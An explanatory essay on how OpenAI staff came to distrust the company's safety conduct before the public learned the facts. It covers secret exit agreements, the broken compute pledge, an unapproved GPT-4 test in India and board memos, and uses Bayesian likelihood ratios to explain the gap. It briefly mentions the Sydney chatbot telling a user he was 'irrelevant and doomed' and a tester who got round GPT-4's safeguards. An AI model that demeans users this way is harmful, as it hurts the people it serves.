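# Why AI lab insiders and outsiders updated differently on lab conduct, 2023–2025

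## What does it mean for news to be already priced in?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald. *OpenAI Exodus*, a running account of that spring's departures, dates his exit to no later than 18 April.

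Several of the best-known reports about OpenAI's conduct came out only afterwards. According to Fortune (2024), Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling future systems more capable than people, wrote on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Vox revealed the same day that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to permanently give up the right to criticise it. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives the date of the Vox report. On 21 May Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with Leike's team, reported that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had publicly promised.

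Whether these reports should have lowered someone's confidence in OpenAI depends on what that person already knew and believed. A reader who had taken the promise at face value had reason to think worse of the company, but a member of Leike's team who had already seen it turn down requests for computing power did not. For that team member, the news was "already priced in".

The documented cases of staff who lost confidence before the public had the facts come mostly from OpenAI. Similar complaints have since emerged at its rival Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

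### OpenAI, AGI and lab conduct

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit business in 2019 and became widely known when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Neither definition comes with a date, so Kokotajlo's loss of confidence concerned future behaviour that nobody could observe in 2024 and that everyone, including him, had to judge from what the company had already done.

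OpenAI is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Lab conduct here means how such a company behaves on safety: whether it keeps its commitments, tests models before release, and is candid with its board and the public. Conduct matters greatly to people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lists among the risks a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. It adds that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. If both points are right, much depends on decisions that a few companies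 make in private and under commercial pressure. OpenAI accepts part of this. It warns in its charter about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that "we deserve an enormous amount of scrutiny".

### Odds and likelihood ratios

"Priced in" can be defined exactly using probability. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim, such as that OpenAI will behave responsibly around the time of AGI, before taking in a piece of evidence. Their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Both must refer to the same definite claim. For example, Kokotajlo also put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and evidence about OpenAI's conduct may move that figure much less than it moves his trust in OpenAI.

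The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% is 60 to 40, or odds of 3 to 2. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence bears on the claim: it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule:

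posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI will behave responsibly, then learns something that is six times as likely if it won't as if it will. Multiplying the starting odds of 3:2 by the likelihood ratio of 1/6 gives odds of 1:4, or a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

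Several weak pieces of evidence can change a person's mind as much as one strong piece. Kokotajlo told Vox that he "gradually lost trust", and another insider spoke of trust "collapsing bit by bit", both quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Three disappointments that divide the odds by 2, by 2 again and by 1.5 take a person from 60% to 43%, then 27%, then 20%, even though none of the three would make a headline. The multiplication is only valid if the person weighs each item in light of the ones before it. If two colleagues describe the same refused request, for example, the person has learned of only one refusal.

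### The phrase and the market

In finance, news about a company is priced in when the share price has already adjusted for its probable effect, according to the broker Hatch's glossary entry *Priced in*. If investors expect good profits, they buy before the announcement, so the price rises early and may hardly move on the day. According to Econlib, Paul Samuelson and Benoit Mandelbrot explained in the mid-1960s that today's price in a well-functioning market reflects investors' expectations given all the available information. Tomorrow's price should therefore change only if those expectations change.

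The theory depends heavily on what counts as "available" information. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with it, had found by 1970 that share prices rise when inside information is released. Cochrane and Moskowitz conclude in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* that somebody knew the information before the price reflected it. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a 2000 survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes an argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that nobody would pay to gather information if prices already reflected all of it. The more realistic version of the theory is that prices reflect information up to the point where gathering more is no longer worth the expense.

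The idea applies fairly well to beliefs. A fact is priced in for a person when their probability already takes account of it, so its publication gives them no reason to change that probability. In the terms of the last section, the likelihood ratio of the published report, given everything the person already knows, is 1. Evidence that only insiders hold at a given date is private evidence, and its first publication is a revelation. A revelation can still give insiders new evidence if the company reacts to it. After the Vox article, Altman apologised, said that he had not known about the provision for cancelling equity, and promised that OpenAI would not use it. That response was new evidence even for staff who had known about the contract for years, however they interpreted it.

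The comparison with markets fails in two ways. First, a share has one price at a time, but members of the public hold different probabilities, so news can be priced in for one person and new to another. Both cases appear in the comments under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. One commenter had already concluded that OpenAI's safety researchers were powerless to change the company's direction, and so did not think their leaving made a catastrophe more likely. Another had suspected the same thing without being sure, and called the resignations a "significant negative update".

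The other difference is that a trader who misjudges the news loses money, while people lose nothing by claiming after the event that they saw it coming. A dated record is better evidence than such a claim. Kokotajlo's is unusually good because he resigned before the revelations and refused to sign the exit agreement. In a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, he wrote that he had believed refusing would cost him equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. His actions show when he reached his judgment and how firmly he held it, but not whether he was right.

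### Surprise and evidential force

People who say news "was priced in" often mean only that it didn't surprise them. Investors tend to treat the two as the same. Bayer, writing for an investment research firm, says that common knowledge is priced in and surprises are not. This works reasonably well for shares because the news is usually about what investors are pricing. Profits above expectations, for example, make the company worth more than investors had thought. With lab conduct, the event and the claim are different things. The event might be a broken promise in 2023, while the claim is about behaviour at some later date when much more is at stake. A person's surprise depends on how probable they thought the event was overall, but the event's bearing on the claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event would be if the claim were true than if it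 were false.

The table shows four events as they might look to someone who starts at 60% on the claim that the company will behave responsibly.

| Event | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Overall probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company secretly bars former staff from criticising it for life | 1% | 6% | 3% | 20% |
| The company misses a pledge on safety resources | 15% | 90% | 45% | 20% |
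| A senior researcher resigns six months to the day after a board vote | 3% | 3% | 3% | 60% |
| The company asks staff to keep trade secrets | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The secret ban would astonish this person and the missed pledge would not, yet both should take them from 60% to 20%. The date of the resignation is as unlikely as the ban and has no bearing on the claim at all. (Commenters on LessWrong did spend some time counting the days between the board's vote to remove Altman in November 2023 and the resignations of May 2024.)

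So a person who responds to the missed pledge with "of course they did" and stays at 60% has made a mistake, because they had given a miss only a 45% chance. Had they learnt that the company kept its pledge, their probability should have risen to about 93%, so learning that it missed the pledge should lower it. A lack of surprise justifies barely changing the estimate only when the person was nearly certain beforehand. If they were already 98% sure that the pledge had failed, confirmation can move them from 60% to no lower than about 59%, whatever the likelihood ratio, because they have already made nearly all of the adjustment.

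People may also be unsurprised by a practice because responsible and irresponsible companies engage in it equally often. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) come close to this. One participant in the thread that simeon_c began had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them entirely standard, but found agreements not to criticise a company far more troubling. The exit agreement that Vox described was of this second type. Its reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote, "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." A reader who heard only that OpenAI made its staff sign NDAs, without learning the terms, could reasonably have thought little of it.

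### Insiders and outsiders to a fact

An insider is someone who had non-public access to a particular fact, and an outsider is someone who depended on public information for it. The same person can be an insider on one fact and an outsider on another, so job titles are a poor guide, even at the top. Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that was supposed to oversee the company, but Fortune (2024) reported her saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." The product staff were insiders on that launch and, if her account is right, the board members were outsiders. Whether an executive was an insider can also be disputed. Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision in the exit agreements, and Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

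Safety staff were the next closest to the facts that mattered most in May 2024. The Superalignment team, which Leike led with the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, knew about the refused requests for computing power because it had made them. Other employees might hear of such things informally or not at all, and someone who had never tried to leave the company could know as little about its exit agreement as an outsider. *Call on AI companies* argues that many risks will be visible only to insiders. That is plausible, though any one risk may be visible to only a few of them.

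Well-connected outsiders, such as researchers at other organisations with friends at OpenAI, had partial information. Before the Vox article, one participant in the LessWrong thread had inferred from the guarded behaviour of former employees that OpenAI's agreements must be "very comprehensive and limiting". Another reasoned from normal industry practice that Kokotajlo had probably given up only unvested equity, which any leaver loses. That participant later added a correction that OpenAI had made equity staff had already earned conditional on signing the agreement.

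Close followers of the field had no such friends to ask, but they read the forums, kept lists of departures and remembered what the company had promised. Being prominent did not by itself give anyone more information than this. In November 2023, a week after the board tried to remove Altman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was publicly asking the same question as everyone else, "what did Ilya see?" (Fortune, 2024). The general public knew the least. Many people first learned of OpenAI's pledge on computing power from an article reporting that the company had broken it.

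## What did OpenAI's staff know before the public did?

OpenAI's staff knew about many of the episodes that later damaged the company's reputation long before the public did, in one case nearly seven years earlier. The disclosure lag is the time between insiders learning a fact and its first publication.

Many of the dates in this section rely on a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on 6 April 2026, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work there and now runs Anthropic. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes long passages from the investigation. He thinks Altman deserved to lose his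 job in 2023, so his choice of passages probably leans against Altman, though he also thought the article sometimes strained to make things look suspicious. Other details had appeared by the end of March 2025, when Business Today (2025) covered an extract from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter.

| Fact | Who knew | When they knew | First published | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
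| Microsoft could block OpenAI from merging with another company | Dario Amodei and at least one colleague | June 2019 | April 2026 | 6 years 10 months |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board | The board | November 2022 | 28 May 2024 | 18 months |
| Microsoft tested a new Bing chatbot in India | Some OpenAI staff | Late 2022 | February 2023 | About 3 months |
| The India test skipped a required safety review | Some OpenAI staff and a director, Tasha McCauley | Around the end of 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 months |
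| Only one of three changes to GPT-4 had the safety approval that Altman claimed for all three | Another director, Helen Toner | Some time after winter 2022 | March 2025 | Up to 2 years 3 months |
| A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages | Staff and the board | April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | About 15 months |
| The superalignment team was not getting the computing power OpenAI had promised | The team | Between mid-2023 and May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | Under a year |
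| The team got only 1–2% of the company's computing power, by an account that OpenAI disputes | The team and close colleagues | By May 2024 | April 2026 | At least 22 months |
| Sutskever compiled examples of Altman's alleged deceptions | Sutskever and fellow directors | Autumn 2023 | March 2025; more of the contents in April 2026 | About 17 months; about 2½ years |

Any earlier, less noticed report would shorten some of these lags. For example, Amodei and his sister Daniela had criticised OpenAI and Altman in general terms before the New Yorker obtained Amodei's notes, and by June 2025 Fortune (2025) was citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on the subject. The dates when insiders learned things are even less certain, because many come from memory.

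### The Microsoft deal of 2019

Amodei had argued for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the clause meant that if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and put its resources behind that company. When Microsoft was preparing to invest in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to keep the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger under the clause.

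According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then had a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Anyone could read the charter, but only people who had seen the Microsoft contract knew that a commercial partner could prevent OpenAI from keeping one of its main promises. Outsiders who gave the company credit for that promise gave it too much. It is less clear how much the discovery should have lowered an insider's confidence, because a company that meant to keep the promise might still have accepted the veto if it needed the money. Altman's denial would be more damaging, unless he didn't know what the contract contained, but the story comes from one side of a dispute.

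Amodei's notes describe relations getting worse over the following months. At one meeting, Altman told him and Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied it. (Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".) The Amodeis left with several colleagues in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their departure was public, but the notes, in which Amodei had written "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," were not. He now has a commercial interest in OpenAI looking bad, which may affect what he tells reporters. It can't have affected notes he took while he worked there, though he may have written them in anger.

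### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. On 23 November one user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) reported the complaint the following February, after a journalist's disturbing conversation with Sydney had gone viral. Semafor noted that Microsoft hadn't initially revealed the Indian test.

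So outsiders knew within about three months that a test had happened. They did not know that the chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's unreleased new model, or that the safety panel hadn't approved it. Microsoft's later statement would, if anything, have reassured them. In a document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023, the company wrote that it had applied the joint review process to several models, including GPT-4. This could be true even if the review came before GPT-4's general release but not before the test, but a reader who didn't know about the test had no reason to ask about the timing.

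Kokotajlo told the public about the missing review in June 2024. According to the NZ Herald, he said that he had heard about it from others and that the safety panel did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Outsiders who read both statements had one man's second-hand account and a large company's flat denial, so they could reasonably have stayed undecided.

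Later reports supported Kokotajlo. Hagey wrote in 2025 that the test had used GPT-4 without approval. The New Yorker added that an employee had taken McCauley aside after a board meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. It also reported that Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, thought the matter had been "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, anyone who had believed Microsoft's earlier denial was misinformed for almost two years.

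The accounts still disagree about who was responsible. *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, says Altman allowed the test to go ahead without approval. Madhyamam Online's summary of the New Yorker article says OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft proceeded anyway, and OpenAI's leadership wasn't told at the time. If the second account is right, the test itself is mainly evidence about Microsoft. The aftermath is more direct evidence about OpenAI, because the safety panel was partly its own and, if Kokotajlo is right, did nothing after learning that a partner had ignored it.

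### The hacked forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology, and copied details of the technology's design. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the original New York Times report. They also told the board, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

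The executives didn't tell the public because nobody had stolen customers' or partners' information and they believed the hacker wasn't working for another country. A responsible company might well have reached the same decision, so the silence is weaker evidence about lab conduct than it first appears. Staff had more evidence because they could also see how the company responded. Some began to question how seriously it took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work on preventing harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

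OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. The company said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. He mentioned the breach in passing on a podcast shortly before the Times published the details. News of the breach took about 15 months to reach the newspapers, even though the whole company had heard about it at a meeting.

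### The promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in mid-2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. The New Yorker estimated that a fifth of OpenAI's was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that it influenced where people chose to work.

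The public learned in May 2024 that OpenAI hadn't kept the promise, but didn't learn how large the shortfall may have been until two years later. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed the better hardware was being used for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

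The two percentages are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, while the four people estimated a share of all the company's compute. If that total had doubled by the time they were judging it, a fully kept promise would have come to only 10% of it. For 1–2% to count as full delivery, the total would have had to grow ten to twenty times, and the team existed for less than a year. The different totals could therefore explain some of the gap but almost certainly not all of it.

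Leike had also complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The first public report did not include this exchange, so outsiders in May 2024 could still suppose that OpenAI had meant what it said and then run short of chips because its products were so popular. Murati's answer makes that explanation much less likely. If she was right, OpenAI had made a public promise about safety without good reason to think it could keep it.

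### Sutskever's memos

By autumn 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, had lost confidence in Altman. He gathered about seventy pages of messages from Slack, the company's internal chat service, to show why Altman and the president, Greg Brockman, shouldn't be running the company. He sent the pages as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. One memo opens by listing "Lying" first among the things Altman does in "a consistent pattern".

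Many of the examples are small. In one, Altman is supposed to have offered the same job to two people. In another, he told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. In a more serious one, Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, didn't need to go before the safety panel, but the head lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz thinks it was reasonable to skip the panel for this model but unacceptable to misreport the lawyer's opinion.

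The New Yorker found no "smoking gun" in either Sutskever's memos or Amodei's notes. The case depends on many examples taken together, but Sutskever picked the examples in the memos to persuade the board to remove Altman, and such a selection leaves out the occasions when Altman told the truth. Many of the screenshots also came from Murati, so the examples are less independent than their number suggests.

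Murati repeated part of the story under oath in May 2026, when she testified by video in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer, had brought against OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety panel. She also said she had worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported. The jury sided with Altman over Musk, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict has little bearing on the memos, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had improperly turned itself from a charity into a business.

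The directors were judging Altman's honesty more than his safety policies. A few weeks after they voted to remove him, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. Sutskever connected the two, concluding that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". That is a reasonable inference, since a board can't check whether the company is being careful unless it can rely on what the chief executive tells it.

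### What the board did not know

OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss its chief executive, but they knew less than his employees did about several of these facts. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning the India test, and McCauley heard about it from an employee. By Toner's account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

In winter 2022 Altman told the board that the safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons. They were alarmed to discover that when he became chief executive, he had privately agreed with Brockman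 and Sutskever to step down if both asked him to. All three men confirm the agreement, though Brockman calls it informal. Sutskever, himself a director, therefore knew about it before his fellow directors did.

Someone outside OpenAI could know more about its main product than the board did. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan describes testing GPT-4 before its release by trying to make it misbehave. He found that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get round its safeguards.

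Toner said publicly in May 2024 that Altman had for years been "withholding information" and "misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", Fortune reported. On this account, the directors lost confidence in him partly because they found out how much they hadn't known. The facts they had missed mattered less to them than the discovery that his briefings were unreliable, which gave them reason to doubt everything else he had told them, including whatever had reassured them.

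### How staff lost confidence

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and soon began forecasting AI progress. He later said he had arrived with "substantial hope" that the company would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer. By his account, he then saw that the safety panel rarely slowed anything down, and he heard about the India test. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more of its time and resources into guarding against AI's risks. Altman said he agreed, but not much changed.

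A responsible chief executive might have given the same answer and needed time to act on it. Each further month without action made that explanation less likely, although nothing happened in those months that a newspaper could have reported. Kokotajlo told Vox that he lost trust "gradually", and this is one way that could happen. In his April 2024 resignation email, he wrote that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". His LessWrong profile gives the same reason for leaving, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. The evidence for a slow decline before that email is his own later description. The email would look the same if he had remained fairly hopeful until early 2024 and then lost confidence quickly.

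William Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI in February 2024, before any of that spring's revelations. He explained why in June, when he joined Kokotajlo and others in calling for more openness from AI companies. He said he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world to "see what happens and fix them afterward". By then he had read the same news as everyone else, which may have affected how he described his reasons, and he may also have had others. His departure is good evidence that he was unhappy by February, but his later explanation is weaker evidence of why.

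Leike's statement about "shiny products" is a contemporaneous record of his reasons for leaving. He made it on 17 May 2024, as he left, four days before Fortune reported the broken promise on compute. An earlier incident suggests that he already distrusted what Altman told staff. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise between five and seven trillion dollars for a venture called ChipCo. Many employees first learned of the plan from the newspaper, as the public did. When Altman assured an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", Leike sent him a message urging him not to give the false impression that the effort had been approved. The message is dated evidence of a dispute over candour, though the public learned of it only in 2026. Leike's complaint to Murati about compute is undated.

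The anonymous insider who told Vox that trust collapsed "bit by bit" compared it to "dominoes falling one by one", according to The Decoder. This description fits Kokotajlo's account well, but it has the least evidence behind it, because the speaker is unnamed and no known email or resignation supports it. Readers also can't tell whether the insider reached this view independently or after long conversations with colleagues such as Kokotajlo.

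### How early did they change their minds?

Amodei and Sutskever provide the best evidence that some insiders updated early. Both privately wrote down their distrust years before the public could read it, and both acted on it. Amodei left in 2020, and Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023. Later revelations could not have influenced either of them. Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", but this comes from an article published in 2025 and so depends more on other people's memories.

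How far Kokotajlo was ahead of the public depends on the revelation. He resigned about a month before Vox reported on the exit agreements, about seven weeks before the missing safety review in India became public, and almost two years before the 1–2% compute figure did. He was also the source of the report about the missing review. His loss of confidence and the public's first news of that lapse therefore came partly from the same hearsay, so the report was not independent confirmation that he had been right.

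Written records can conflict as well. When OpenAI created its for-profit company, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the arrangement undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record him voting against it, but OpenAI produced minutes that record an abstention and says several employees remember him abstaining. The New Yorker reported that a lawyer had warned his dissent might invite an investigation, and that the company then changed the vote, apparently without his consent. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so he was not neutral either.

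Some of what insiders saw should have raised their confidence in the company. OpenAI executives once discussed raising money by getting countries to compete to fund the company, and approached at least one potential donor. Brockman says he wasn't serious. The company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. An employee could take this as a sign that OpenAI listened to its staff. But Page Hedley, who was appalled by the plan, concluded that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of starting a war between great powers.

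Most insiders left no early record of lost confidence. When the board removed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to resign unless he came back. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. They left after the resignations and revelations of May, so their departures don't show what they thought before then. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on a two-year leave at OpenAI, had been part of the superalignment team. About a week after Leike resigned, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the news "came as a shock to me and others".

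## Why did outsiders learn it so late?

Most people who left OpenAI signed a contract that barred them from ever criticising the company and from telling anyone about the contract. The contract, which the public found out about in May 2024, was only part of the reason outsiders had heard so little. Ordinary confidentiality rules covered most of the facts staff knew, and those rules stayed in force after OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism.

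### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that is often worth more than their salaries. Equity "vests" in stages as an employee stays, and people in the technology industry usually regard vested equity as pay they have already received. Staff who left OpenAI found that keeping their vested equity depended on what they signed.

The ban on criticism dates from at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that reproduces parts of the agreement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision threatening equity had been in place since 2019. Under that provision, departing employees received a letter saying they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested equity.

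A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and companies often ask for one. OpenAI's also required signers to promise not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm its reputation, and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises became liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit.

An ordinary severance deal offers extra money, often a few weeks' or months' pay, which departing employees can turn down if they want to stay free to criticise the company. OpenAI offered them only the equity they had already earned, so refusing could cost them years of pay.

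They also had little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the letter allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, a company representative insisted on seven days. Another person asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's conclusion that most people gave in.

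One employee hired a lawyer and refused the first agreement. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said he might not be able to sell it. OpenAI shares aren't traded on a stock exchange, so staff have to wait for a "tender offer", an occasional sale that the company arranges. Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own the equity but might never get any money for it. OpenAI could exclude a critic from these sales and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

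The agreement might not have held up in court. A former employee who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, signed it and later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. According to IT Brew (2024), the US labour board had severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements the year before, though its decision didn't protect supervisors. But somebody would have had to risk their equity to find out. For a person with $2 million at stake, even a 10% chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $200,000 for publishing a critical blog post.

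The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. Not all of them felt silenced. The METR employee had assumed that it allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and had never realised that OpenAI might take back the equity or block its sale. This person cared more about keeping a reputation for honouring agreements than about the money.

### How the agreements became public

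The secrecy clause bound only people who signed it, and Kokotajlo refused to sign. He was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but he took on no new obligations when he left. According to TIME's profile of him, he risked about $2 million in equity. Others may also have refused, but Kokotajlo said publicly that he had, and he gave details to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper.

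Piper's first article, published on 17 May 2024, reported that people could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement or later broke it. Willison reproduced the passage the same day. OpenAI told Piper that it would no longer take equity from people who refused. Altman apologised on 18 May, and Piper published many of the documents on 22 May. OpenAI had threatened people's equity for about five years, and it began releasing former staff from the agreement on 23 May, six days after the first report.

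Many current employees didn't know this either. They had no reason to see the contract until they resigned, and it stopped former colleagues from warning them. The news caused an uproar inside the company, partly because staff learned that their own vested equity was less secure than they had thought.

### What did Altman know?

Altman said in his apology that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity". Nothing in the documents Vox published contradicts this, but OpenAI had no need to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeyed, so the claim is weak evidence of how the company behaved.

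Altman's second claim, about the provision for cancelling equity, was that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The documents make this harder to believe. Business Insider, citing Vox's second article, reported that on 10 April 2023 Altman signed incorporation papers for the company that manages staff equity. Under those papers, owners would lose their vested equity if they didn't sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and decide who could take part in tender offers.

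Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had signed related documents. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement that contained the ban on criticism. Kwon and Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, signed the letter demanding a release. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

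Altman's signature is weak evidence that he knew about the clause. Chief executives sign long legal documents that other people write, and he would probably have signed these either way. The clause itself is stronger evidence. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and it is hard to see why company lawyers would add such a term without consulting anyone senior.

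The timing of the correction looks bad for OpenAI, whatever Altman knew. In an internal message after the first article, Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. OpenAI was still issuing exit papers with the same kind of terms on 29 April, so if Kwon's dates are right, it probably kept using the threat after its own staff had found the problem.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). He concluded that Altman was probably also lying about how seriously OpenAI took its charter. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if the lawsuit succeeded.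 This makes it less likely that he spoke out for financial gain, but it doesn't show that he knew what Altman had read before signing.

### The release of former staff

In a message on 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism or a ban on recruiting its staff, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company promised to remove the ban on criticism from future exit papers.

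OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement clauses made an exception for people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. One former employee guessed that the exception applied mainly to the people who had left to found Anthropic. If so, some of the insiders who had distrusted Altman the longest may have remained restricted.

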